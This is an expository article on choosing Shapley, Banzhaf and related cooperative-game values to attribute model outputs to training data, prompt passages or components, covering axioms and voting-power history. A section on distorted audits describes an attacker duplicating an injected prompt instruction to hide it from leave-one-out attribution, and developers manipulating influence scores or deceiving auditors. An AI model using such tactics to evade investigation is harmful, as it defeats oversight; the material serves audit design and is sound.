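# Choosing among Shapley, Banzhaf and other cooperative-game concepts for attributing model behavior

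## Model behavior as a cooperative game

Attribution in machine learning means scoring how much each factor contributed to a model's behavior. The behavior might be one sentence in a chatbot's answer or a classifier's accuracy on a whole test set. The factors might be the examples the model learned from, the passages a user pasted into the prompt, or parts of the model itself. Separate research communities grew up around these three kinds of factor, but *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that they share most of their techniques. One technique comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups achieve together and how to divide the result among their members. Lloyd Shapley published the best-known division rule in 1953, and John Banzhaf proposed a different measure in the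 1960s, for power in voting bodies.

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which many papers call the utility function or the characteristic function. In attribution, a player is any unit that receives a score. A coalition S is a subset of the players, and v(S) is the number an experimenter measures when only the players in S are present. In every application, the experimenter decides what counts as one player and what v measures, then removes some players and records how much v changes. The experimenter repeats the removal for many subsets, and a concept such as the Shapley value combines the results into one score per player.

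### Training data, passages and components

When the players are training data, removing one means retraining the model without it. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, describe a small neural network that learns to predict heart disease from the medical histories and diagnoses of 1,000 patients. The patients are the players, and v(S) is the network's accuracy on other patients after training on S alone. A patient's score depends on the dataset, learning algorithm and performance measure, and the same data may be worth more to one algorithm than to another. A player can also be a group of records. Ghorbani and Zou score 22 British health centers as well as individual patients.

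Retraining takes a lot of compute, so *LoRIF* (2026) instead estimates the influence of training examples from gradients, which determine how a model is updated during training. To check such estimates, it reports the real effect of deleting each of 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024. Because training is partly random, the experiment used 50 random seeds, each time training one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one sequence. This took 2,550 training runs of GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards, and covered only single deletions. A complete game with the 50 sequences as players would have 2^50 coalitions, more than a quadrillion.

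Small coalitions cause a different problem, because v must be defined for them too. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary regression with 100 explanatory variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the regression has no unique solution, so the analyst has to invent a rule for those coalitions, such as fitting a modified regression or assigning the same value as having no data.

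Removing passages from a prompt takes much less computation, because the experimenter only has to run the finished model again without them. In *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), v(S) can be the probability that the model produces its original output given the instruction and only the passages in S. If a company's interface returns text without probabilities, *TracLLM* instead measures how closely the new text matches the old. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly treats single sentences as the players, though a player could also be a word or a document. To score one statement inside a longer answer, it holds the earlier part of the answer fixed and measures the probability of that statement alone.

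Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "citation". A passage may support a statement, so that a reader who checked the passage would find the statement there, or it may have caused the model to generate the statement. Games built on removing passages measure causation. For example, if a model misreads a passage and writes something false, no passage supports the false statement, but removing the misread passage would change it.

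When the players are components, the experimenter switches off parts of a trained model. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, set the parameters of chosen components to zero, for example the 2,306 filters of a small image classifier, and measure how strongly the model still favors the correct label. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) treat as players the 256 "experts" of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, subnetworks that a router selects among as it processes text. Shah and colleagues warn that switching a component off does not remove it from the computation, a problem with no exact parallel when the players are training data. The later layers still receive the component's zeros, which they were not trained to handle. Part of the measured change may therefore come from this unfamiliar input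 rather than from losing the work the component normally does.

### From marginal contributions to a score

Suppose a user asks a language model whether Alice or Charlie is taller and supplies three passages. Passages A and B are the same sentence, which states that Alice is taller than Bob. Passage C states that Bob is taller than Charlie. (The two sentences come from an example by Wang and colleagues; the duplicate is added here.) Let v(S) be 1 if the model answers "Alice" from the passages in S, and 0 otherwise. An idealized model that never guesses needs C and at least one of A and B to answer "Alice". So v is 1 for {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for the other five coalitions, including the empty one.

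The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Passage A contributes 1 to the coalition {C}. It contributes nothing to the empty coalition or to {B}, because C is missing, and nothing to {B, C}, because its copy, B, is already present. Passage C contributes 1 to {A}, {B} and {A, B}, and nothing to the empty coalition.

Leave-one-out uses a single one of these numbers, the player's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the others:

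leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N ∖ {i})

Deleting either A or B alone changes nothing because the other remains. Deleting C eliminates the answer, so the scores for (A, B, C) are (0, 0, 1).

The Shapley value averages over every coalition S that does not contain i:

Shapley(i) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials are easier to understand in terms of arrival orders. The players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and each is credited with the change it makes on entering. Three passages can arrive in six orders. A makes a difference only in the order C, A, B, so it gets 1/6, and by symmetry B also gets 1/6. C makes a difference whenever it does not come first, which happens in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3.

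The raw Banzhaf value is the plain average over the same coalitions:

Banzhaf(i) = (1 / 2^(n−1)) × Σ_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Each passage could join any of four coalitions of the other two. A and B each make a difference to one of the four and C to three, so the scores are (1/4, 1/4, 3/4).

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
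| Raw Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 5/4 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values both average a player's marginal contributions to coalitions, and differ only in the weights. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) writes both as one formula, in which a coalition of t players has weight 1/(n × C(n−1, t)) for Shapley, where C(n−1, t) is the number of coalitions of that size, and 1/2^(n−1) for Banzhaf. With eleven players, Shapley gives the empty coalition a weight of 1/11 and each coalition of five a weight of 1/2,772, whereas Banzhaf gives every coalition 1/1,024. Shapley thus gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions, as *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) points out. Other concepts use different weights, and the least core does not average marginal contributions.

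Which of the three scores to use depends on the question. Leave-one-out suits someone who plans to delete one passage and keep the rest, and it correctly shows that deleting A would change nothing. The Shapley value suits someone who wants to divide a fixed total among the passages, because the scores add up to the value of the full set minus that of the empty set. The raw Banzhaf value suits someone who does not know which other passages will be present and gives each an independent 50% chance of being included. It equals the average of v over coalitions that contain the player minus the average over those that do not. For C, this is 3/4 − 0 = 3/4.

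Duplicates like A and B occur in practice. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt about the release date of a television season in which an honest passage gives the date and an injected instruction orders the model to output the same date. Either one is enough to produce the answer, so leave-one-out can give both a score near zero. Duplicates also occur among model components such as attention heads, small units that move information between words. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), identifies three heads that can stand in for one another.

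### Four uses of a score

Totals matter when the scores are used to set payments. If the three passages had separate owners and the answer earned $60, Shapley values would give the owners of A, B and C $10, $10 and $40. Raw Banzhaf values would give them $15, $15 and $45, which add up to $75. Dividing the raw values by their sum gives the normalized Banzhaf index and payments of $12, $12 and $36. Leave-one-out would give everything to C's owner. Its scores happen to add up to 1 in this game, but if either A or B were enough for the answer without C, leave-one-out would give every owner $0.

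Many applications need only a ranking. Wang and Jia (2022) observe in *Data Banzhaf* that filtering bad training data means removing the lowest-scoring examples, and multiplying every score by the same positive constant would not change which ones are removed. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) similarly ranks the passages in a prompt to drop the least useful. All three concepts rank C above A and B. But if an irrelevant passage D is added, leave-one-out gives A, B and D the same score of zero. A filter that discards every passage with a score of zero would then remove both copies and lose the answer.

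Finding a culprit means tracing a bad output to its cause. Google's AI search summaries once recommended glue to a user whose cheese would not stick to the pizza, and Wang and colleagues trace the advice to a joke Reddit comment in the model's context. The exact scores matter little here, as long as every responsible passage can be told apart from the rest. Wang and colleagues distinguish outputs that require several passages together from outputs that any one of several passages can produce. The height example combines both cases, and both Shapley and Banzhaf give all three passages a positive score.

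The last use is predicting the effect of a removal. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines data attribution as estimating how the output would change if a training example were removed or reweighted. A common test of such predictions is the linear datamodeling score. To apply it to prompts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random sets of passages, add up the scores of those that remain, and check whether the sums rank the trials in the same order as the measured probabilities. For training data, each trial requires training a new model.

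A method can predict the effect of single deletions correctly and still be wrong about group deletions. Leave-one-out correctly predicts no loss from deleting A alone, but it also predicts no loss from deleting A and B together, when the actual loss is total. For the pair, the Shapley scores predict a loss of 1/3 and the Banzhaf scores a loss of 1/2. No list of fixed scores can be right about every removal in this game, because the losses do not add. Among formulas that add a constant and one fixed number for each player in the coalition, the one with the smallest squared error over all coalitions uses the raw Banzhaf values as those numbers. ContextCite fits a formula of this kind to randomly chosen subsets of the prompt, with a penalty that pushes most scores to zero, so *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) counts it as a use of the Banzhaf value. *Learning to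 Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes similar fits for training examples and model internals. The subsets in Shah and colleagues' fits leave 90 to 95 percent of the components running, so their scores describe a nearly intact model.

### Who might distort an audit

In an audit, someone may have a stake in the scores. For example, a data contributor who expects payment wants a high score. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, describe how a contributor could seek one by splitting one dataset across several accounts, submitting valuable examples twice, or adding paraphrases of them. Each of these tactics changes the set of players without changing the scoring rule.

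An attacker who plants a malicious instruction in the context wants the model to obey it and the investigator to overlook it. If only A and C were in the prompt, A's leave-one-out score would be 1. The attacker can lower that score to 0 by adding B, a copy of A, without weakening A's effect on the answer.

Whoever computes the scores chooses v, and so can distort the scores without altering the data, the prompt or the model. Diehl and Wilson consider a bad-faith valuator who searches among defensible value functions for one that favors certain contributors. In their regression example, several rules for the small coalitions look equally reasonable, which gives such a valuator room to choose.

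The developer controls the model being studied. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that whoever trains a model can shift the influence scores of chosen training examples while keeping accuracy similar. A developer can also alter the answers an auditor receives. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) studies this for fairness audits, which compare how often a model gives a favorable decision to two groups. With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a provider can hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. An attribution audit depends on honest answers in the same way if an outside auditor measures v(S) through the developer's interface. If the developer also computes the scores, as can easily happen with a proprietary model, it controls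 both the model and the choice of v.

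## The axioms that separate Shapley, Banzhaf and other averages

In the height example, passage A scored 0 under leave-one-out, 1/6 under the Shapley value and 1/4 under the raw Banzhaf value. All three scores come from the same eight values of v, so further measurement cannot settle the disagreement. Game theorists compare such rules by axioms, which are requirements that a rule must meet in every possible game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring a model's input features, argues that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually comes down to which axioms one prefers. Axioms are also useful in an audit, because the parties can agree on them before anyone knows whose score they will raise.

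### Four axioms that single out the Shapley value

Only the Shapley value satisfies efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the null-player property together, as Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) recall in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. We write φ_i(v) for player i's score in the game v.

Symmetry requires two players to get equal scores if they make the same difference to every coalition that contains neither of them. This condition depends on their effect on v, not their content. If a model relies more on the start of a prompt than on the middle, two copies of a sentence in those positions can have different marginal contributions, so symmetry allows them different scores.

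The null-player axiom gives a score of zero to any player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is zero. The slightly stronger dummy axiom gives a score of c to any player who adds the same amount c to every coalition.

If v and w are the value functions for two tasks with the same players, linearity requires that φ_i(v + w) = φ_i(v) + φ_i(w) and that multiplying v by a constant multiplies every score by that constant. So when v counts the test questions a model answers correctly, a training example's score for the whole test is the sum of its scores for the individual questions.

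Efficiency fixes the total: the scores of all players add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Shapley listed three axioms, and his version of efficiency already includes the null-player axiom. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, he required that if a coalition T includes everyone who affects the game, its members share exactly v(T). An irrelevant player can join T without changing v(T), so that player must score zero.

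The proof that these axioms leave only one rule starts with unanimity games. For a coalition T, the unanimity game u_T has the value 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null, so they score zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so they score the same, and by efficiency their scores add up to 1. Each member must therefore score 1/|T|.

Every other game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, after one small adjustment. Subtracting v(∅) from all values of v makes the empty coalition worth zero and changes no score, because in a constant game every player is null. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, gives the weights for a game adjusted in this way:

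v = Σ_T d_T × u_T, where d_T = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S)

The weight d_T is the part of T's value that no smaller coalition inside T accounts for, and it can be negative. Linearity then determines the score in v from the scores in the unanimity games:

φ_i(v) = Σ_{T containing i} d_T / |T|

The game in the height example is u_{A,C} + u_{B,C} − u_{A,B,C}. Either copy together with C produces the answer, and the last term removes the double count when both copies are present with C. Passage A scores 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 and C scores 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, as they did with the six arrival orders.

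### Dropping efficiency

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out which rules remain when efficiency is dropped. They wanted to measure a player's prospects in a given role, and considered efficiency natural only for fair division. They kept symmetry and linearity and added two mild conditions. Monotonicity rules out negative scores in games where an extra player never lowers v. Projection requires each player's score in an additive game to equal the fixed amount that player contributes whoever else is present. A rule that meets all four conditions is called a semivalue.

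Dubey and colleagues proved that each semivalue corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over a number p between 0 and 1. To obtain a player's score, draw p from the distribution, include every other player independently with probability p, and record the player's marginal contribution to the resulting coalition. The score is the average over many repetitions. With μ for the distribution, the formula is:

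φ_i(v) = ∫ Σ_S p^|S| × (1 − p)^(n − 1 − |S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] dμ(p)

One of the two proofs by Dubey and colleagues uses de Finetti's theorem. They treat the weights on the coalitions a given player might join as the probabilities that exactly those other players are present. By symmetry, each probability depends only on the coalition's size. They also assume an infinite supply of potential players, most of whom have no effect in any given game, so the probabilities for small player sets must be consistent with those for large ones. De Finetti showed that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events with these properties behaves as if someone first drew a probability p and then tossed independent coins that each land heads with probability p.

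Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, list the distributions of p that produce the rules common in machine learning. A fixed p gives a weighted Banzhaf value. For example, p = 1/2 gives the raw Banzhaf value, p = 1 gives leave-one-out because all the other players are present, and p = 0 gives the value of a player alone minus that of the empty coalition. A uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, the only semivalue that is also efficient.

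Kwon and Zou's Beta Shapley (2022) uses a beta distribution for p, from a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. In their notation, Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to p^(β − 1) × (1 − p)^(α − 1). Beta(1, 1) is uniform and gives the Shapley value. Beta(16, 1) favors small values of p and therefore small coalitions.

Unanimity games make the differences easy to compute. In a unanimity game with t members, a member changes the value only when the other t − 1 are all present, which happens with probability p^(t − 1). A member's semivalue is the average of p^(t − 1) over the distribution of p, which is 1/t for Shapley, 1/2^(t − 1) for Banzhaf and 1 for leave-one-out. In the height example, A's Banzhaf score is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and its leave-one-out score is 1 − 1 = 0.

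The distribution of p also determines the size weights, the share of the total weight that falls on coalitions of each size. With five players, each can join a coalition of zero to four others:

| | p | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | uniform | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Raw Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Weighted Banzhaf value | 0.8 | 1/625 | 16/625 | 96/625 | 256/625 | 256/625 |
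| Beta Shapley | Beta(4, 1) | 35/70 | 20/70 | 10/70 | 4/70 | 1/70 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf weightings differ more as the number of players grows. With 1,001 training examples, Shapley gives the same total weight to each size of subset of the other examples, from 0 to 1,000, while Banzhaf puts about 95 percent of its weight on sizes between 469 and 531. A raw Banzhaf value therefore measures an example's effect on models trained on about half the data. It contains almost no information about the effect of adding the example to a handful of others or removing it from the full set.

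The least-squares fit that yields the raw Banzhaf values weights all coalitions equally. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* notes that if the fit instead weights each coalition by its probability when each player is present with probability p, it yields the weighted Banzhaf values for that p. Shah and colleagues do not mention these values, but their fits leave 90 to 95 percent of a model's components running, and so approximate weighted Banzhaf values with p between 0.9 and 0.95.

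Machine-learning papers often use "semivalue" for a broader class. Liu and colleagues apply the word to any weighted average whose weights depend only on coalition size, and Li and Yu find the same usage in Wang and Jia's work. Under this definition, a rule could use one set of size weights for 100 players and an unrelated set for 101. Li and Yu state the missing condition as a separate axiom called consistency, which requires everyone else's score to stay the same when a player who contributes nothing joins the game.

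They also give a rule that fails it. For three players, the rule puts all its weight on coalitions of exactly one other player. If a useless fourth player joins, each old coalition can occur with or without that player. The three-player rule gave no weight to the empty coalition, so a consistent four-player rule cannot give weight to coalitions of size zero or one. The three-player rule also gave no weight to coalitions of two, which excludes sizes two and three and leaves no size that can receive weight.

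The distinction has no effect for a single dataset of fixed size, because Dubey and colleagues show that any non-negative size weights that sum to one satisfy their axioms on a fixed set of players. But an auditor who compares scores before and after someone adds players needs consistency, because without it a contributor could change other people's scores by registering empty files.

### Merging two players

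A condition about mergers can also replace efficiency. Suppose the owners of two passages combine them into one player, so that both are present or both are absent. A rule is 2-efficient if the merged player's score always equals the sum of the two separate scores.

Lehrer, in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988), kept three standard axioms for semivalues and replaced the fourth axiom of an earlier characterization with a condition that relates a game to one with fewer players. Unanimity games show why, among semivalues, 2-efficiency leads to Banzhaf. Under 2-efficiency, when two players merge, the merged player scores the sum of their separate scores. In a two-member unanimity game, each member scores the average of p. Merging them leaves one player, who scores 1, so the average of p must be 1/2. In a three-member game, each member scores the average of p². Merging two of them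 produces a two-member game in which the merged player scores 1/2, so the average of p² must be 1/4. Since p averages 1/2 and p² averages 1/4, p has zero variance and is always 1/2.

Casajus later showed that 2-efficiency and the dummy axiom are enough to characterize the Banzhaf value, without linearity or symmetry. The proof adds auxiliary players to a two-player game and merges them in different combinations. The resulting equations force interchangeable players to have the same score. The same paper retracts Casajus's earlier claim that a longer list of axioms contained no redundancy. Both remaining axioms are needed, since the Shapley value satisfies the dummy axiom but is not 2-efficient, and a rule that gives everyone zero is 2-efficient but fails the dummy axiom.

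*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) characterizes the Banzhaf value by symmetry, linearity, 2-efficiency and the null-player axiom. That list is slightly too weak, because doubling every Banzhaf value gives another rule that satisfies all four. The dummy axiom excludes the doubled rule by fixing the scale.

If A and B merge in the height example, the game becomes a two-member unanimity game, and the merged player scores 1/2 under both Banzhaf and Shapley. Before the merger, A and B's Banzhaf scores also added up to 1/2, but their Shapley scores added up to only 1/3. Under leave-one-out, their total rises from 0 to 1. The merger also lowers passage C's Banzhaf score from 3/4 to 1/2, even though C is not part of it. So 2-efficiency preserves the total score of the two players who merge, but other players' scores can change.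 Adding copies is a separate matter, because a copy can change v as well as the list of players.

### What normalizing changes

The normalized Banzhaf index rescales the raw values so that they add up to the total, which gave the owners of A, B and C $12, $12 and $36. But it is no longer 2-efficient. If the owners of A and B merge, they receive $30 together instead of $24, and C's owner receives $6 less.

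The normalized Banzhaf value also violates linearity. Suppose the user asks a second question, whether Bob is taller than Charlie, and this answer earns another $60. Passage C is enough to answer it. Calculating payments for each question separately gives A and B $12 each and C $36 + $60 = $96. Treating both questions as one job worth $120 gives raw values of 1/4, 1/4 and 7/4, and payments of $13.33, $13.33 and $93.33. The owners of A and B each gain $1.33 from a question their passages don't help answer. Under the Shapley value the payments are $10, $10 and $100 either way, so nobody can profit from how the questions are grouped.

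Dividing by the sum causes worse problems when some scores are negative, as they can be for harmful training examples. If the positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the division inflates all of them. If the sum is negative, it also reverses the ranking.

Adding the same amount to every raw score also produces the required total and preserves linearity and the ranking, but it breaks the null-player axiom. With the irrelevant passage D in the prompt, the raw values are 1/4, 1/4, 3/4 and 0, which add up to 1/4 more than the required total. Subtracting 1/16 from each leaves D at −1/16, so at $60 per answer its owner would owe $3.75 even though D contributed nothing. Any correction of this kind must violate one of Shapley's axioms, because only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

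### Whether scores need a fixed total

The Shapley value reaches a fixed total without the side effects of normalizing, but many attribution tasks have no fixed total to divide. Among semivalues, efficiency also selects the uniform distribution of p, and another distribution can rank the players differently. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* describes efficiency as a normalization step that is often regarded as redundant when only the ranking matters. This is correct about scale, but not about the choice of distribution.

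In a game with four data providers, X raises a model's accuracy by 3 percentage points whoever else contributes. Y, Z and W raise it by 10 points together, but only if all three take part. X scores 3 under every semivalue. Y, Z and W each score 10/3 ≈ 3.3 under Shapley, 10/4 = 2.5 under Banzhaf and 10 under leave-one-out. Shapley and leave-one-out therefore rank X last, while Banzhaf ranks it first. For weighted Banzhaf values, which include each other provider with probability p, the order switches at p = √0.3 ≈ 0.55.

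Each of these rankings can be right, depending on how many providers stay. If only half of them are likely to remain, X is the safer partner, because the other three are worthless as soon as one of them leaves. If all four are certain to stay, losing Y would lower v more than losing X. Even someone who only needs a ranking therefore has to choose p, and should match it to the decision. A high p suits small deletions from a nearly complete set, and a low p suits assembling a small dataset from a large pool. Noise in v can be a reason to choose a different p. The Shapley value avoids the choice by averaging over all values of p, which is reasonable when the auditor has no idea how many others will be present.

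The total that an efficient rule divides also depends on the baseline. If a language model gives the right answer with probability 0.90 with no passages and 0.95 with all of them, the passages' scores sum to only 0.05. A passage can state the answer perfectly and still score almost nothing, because the model usually answers correctly without it. This is appropriate for an audit of causes, but a publisher who expected payment for a useful source might object.

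Efficiency lets an outside auditor test whether a reported list of Shapley values has the right sum by measuring only v(N) and v(∅). The auditor would catch someone who raised one score and left the others unchanged, but not someone who moved credit from one player to another.

### The dispute over linearity

Because of linearity, an auditor who has scored every training example for each of 1,000 test questions can find an example's score for any subset of those questions by adding its scores for the individual questions, without recomputing attributions. This doesn't work if v is not a sum over questions, for example if v is 1 when a model passes an exam and 0 when it fails.

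An auditor who has only one game may see no reason to accept an axiom about adding games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) partly answers this objection by showing that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game v even when they are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of v. A subgame is the same experiment with some players permanently excluded, so the auditor does not have to accept linearity for unrelated tasks.

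The Shapley value can also be singled out without assuming linearity. It is the only efficient and symmetric rule under which a player's score depends solely on that player's own marginal contributions. Under any other efficient and symmetric rule, a player's score can therefore change while all its marginal contributions stay the same. This happened to the owners of A and B when the normalized index combined the two questions.

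*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, from 2026, argues against linearity because it can produce bad rankings. The paper judges a ranking by its inclusion AUC, which is the sum of the values of v after each player is added, going from the highest score to the lowest. A good ranking puts the helpful players first and so produces a large sum. For games with three or more players, the paper proves that the possible orders fall into at least two groups such that, for any game and any group, some change to v moves all the best orders into that group without changing any Shapley value. The Shapley values alone therefore cannot identify the best order.

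A game with four players has 16 values of v, and the Shapley value reduces them to four scores. Many changes to the 16 values therefore leave the scores unchanged. Nonlinear rules that return four scores also give identical scores to many different games, so the theorem is partly an argument against summarizing any game by one number per player.

The paper's numerical example uses two games with the same four players. In the first, the Shapley ranking is 4, 3, 2, 1, and its sum of 10 is the highest possible. In the second, the ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, and its sum of 9 is also the highest possible. When the two games are added, their Shapley values add too, which gives the ranking 1, 4, 3, 2. This ranking has a sum of −30, the lowest of all 24 orders, while the best order has a sum of 0.

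The raw Banzhaf value is also linear, but it does much better on the combined game. It ties players 1 and 3 for first place and players 2 and 4 for last, and the resulting orders have sums between −7 and −2, depending on how one breaks the ties. Shapley's very poor result in this example therefore comes from its size weights as well as from linearity. The example, found by random search, is also extreme, since adding a player can change v from 10 to −1.

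As an alternative, the paper fits a constant plus one number per player to all values of v, as the least-squares method does, but minimizes the sum of the absolute errors raised to a power q, which need not be 2. Setting q = 2 gives the raw Banzhaf value. A higher q penalizes large errors more, and in the limit as q goes to infinity, the fit minimizes the largest error. For every finite q above 1, and in this limit, the rule is consistent and monotone, and gives interchangeable players the same score. With more than two players, it is linear only for q = 2. Consistency fails at q = 1, where the fit minimizes the sum of absolute errors.

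In the height example, the raw Banzhaf scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, with the best constant of −1/4, predict a value of 1/2 for passage C alone. The true value is 0, so the error is 1/2, the largest of any prediction. Minimizing the largest error gives scores of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 with a constant of −1/3, and no prediction is off by more than 1/3. The ranking is the same, but the duplicates receive more credit relative to C.

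The paper also compares six nonlinear rules with eleven semivalues on 12 datasets. The players are the input features of small tree-based models, and each result averages over 100 inputs. A nonlinear rule has the highest inclusion AUC on ten of the datasets. Choosing the best of several rules after seeing the results exaggerates what a user could expect, so a comparison between two fixed rules is more informative. The rule with q = 5 beats the raw Banzhaf value on 11 of the 12 datasets, by 0.3 to 34 percent. This is good evidence that requiring linearity makes feature rankings worse. The experiments don't cover training data, passages or model components, so it remains open whether the same is true for them.

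An auditor has to weigh that drawback against the problem with grouped questions. Under a linear rule, a training example's score for a whole test is the same whether someone scores the questions one at a time or together. Under a nonlinear rule the two scores can differ, so a person with a stake in the result could try both methods and report the more favorable score. The parties can prevent this by fixing the list of questions, and how to combine them, before anyone computes a score.

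## What weighted voting shows about measuring influence

Political scientists faced the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf decades before machine-learning researchers did, because both measures apply to voting bodies whose members hold different numbers of votes. In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a coalition wins if its total weight reaches a quota. The notation [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] means a quota of 5, one player with two votes and four players with one vote each. The value v(S) is 1 if coalition S wins and 0 if it loses. A player is pivotal for a coalition if adding that player's votes turns it from losing to winning. The voting rules determine v exactly, so we can use these games to compare the concepts without measurement noise.

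### Votes and influence

From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers of what later became the European Union. Belgium and the Netherlands had two each and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) points out that Luxembourg's vote could never affect the outcome. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so their combined votes could never total 11, the only total at which one more vote would matter.

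The best-known American example is the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York. Two supervisors from the town of Hempstead had nine votes each, North Hempstead had seven, Oyster Bay three, and Glen Cove and Long Beach one each. With a quota of 16 out of 30, any two of the three largest players win, and no coalition wins without two of them. North Hempstead therefore has the same raw Banzhaf value as each Hempstead supervisor, 1/2, and the other three players score 0 despite holding five votes between them.

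The quota in this textbook version may be wrong. By another account, the county originally gave Hempstead 24 of 36 votes and later cut its share to 18, but still required 19 votes, a majority of the original 36. With a quota of 19, the raw Banzhaf values are 15/32 for each Hempstead supervisor, 9/32 each for North Hempstead and Oyster Bay, and 1/32 each for Glen Cove and Long Beach. Every supervisor has some influence, and Oyster Bay's three votes are worth as much as North Hempstead's seven. An error of three votes in the quota is therefore enough to move Oyster Bay from no influence to a tie for third place.

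Such gaps between votes and influence are largest in small bodies. When there are many voters, none has a large share of the votes, and the quota is half the total, the ratio between two voters' raw Banzhaf values is usually close to the ratio between their weights.

### How researchers came to count pivotal votes

The history comes mainly from Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, who describe a series of researchers reinventing one another's ideas. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, published the first scientific measure in 1946, with the voting rules of the new United Nations in mind. He supposed that everyone votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and asked how often a given voter ends up on the winning side. A voter without influence is on the winning side half the time by luck. Penrose therefore measured power by the excess over one half,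 which he doubled in a later book:

power = 2r − 1, where r is the probability of being on the winning side

France was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible divisions of the 1958 Council, so its power was 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 5/16. This equals France's raw Banzhaf value, the probability that its vote is pivotal. A voter is always on the winning side when pivotal, and half the time otherwise. So if a voter is pivotal with probability b, it is on the winning side with probability r = b + (1 − b)/2, which gives 2r − 1 = b.

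Penrose also asked how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. In a country of n voters, one citizen decides a yes-or-no vote only if the others split evenly. If each voter decides by coin toss, the probability of an even split is about √(2/(πn)), or roughly 1 in 125 for 10,000 voters and 1 in 1,250 for a million. A country with 100 times as many voters therefore needs ten times the power in the assembly to give its citizens equal influence. Penrose concluded that a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its number of voters.

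Few people noticed this work, and most readers credited Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik with founding the field in 1954. They applied the Shapley value to voting, where it is called the Shapley–Shubik index. If voters join a coalition in random order, a voter's score is the probability that their arrival makes the coalition win. Shapley and Shubik wrote that any other scheme would lead to logical inconsistency, but Felsenthal and Machover call this claim false. The proof that the Shapley value is unique relies on adding games together, and the sum of two voting games is usually not a voting game, because some coalitions may have a value of 2. In 1975, Pradeep Dubey proved uniqueness for voting games by replacing the addition axiom with a different one.

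John Banzhaf, a lawyer, took up the subject after the US Supreme Court ruled in the early 1960s that every citizen's vote should count as equally as possible. Some local governments hoped to comply by giving legislators from larger districts more votes. In a 1965 article called "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work", Banzhaf argued that the right measure of a legislator's power is the number of voting combinations in which that legislator can change the outcome. He wanted the ratio between two legislators' power, which can be calculated from these counts alone. His followers later divided each legislator's count by the sum of all the counts to produce the normalized Banzhaf index.

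In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman also used pivotal votes to measure power, apparently without knowing Banzhaf's work. He objected that a legislature usually decides whether to take an action, and its members cannot divide the consequences among themselves as they please. He also distinguished a voter's power to prevent action, which is the probability of being pivotal given that a proposal passes, from the power to initiate action, which is the probability of being pivotal given that it fails. If P is the probability that a proposal passes and b is the voter's raw Banzhaf value, these probabilities are b/(2P) and b/(2(1 − P)).

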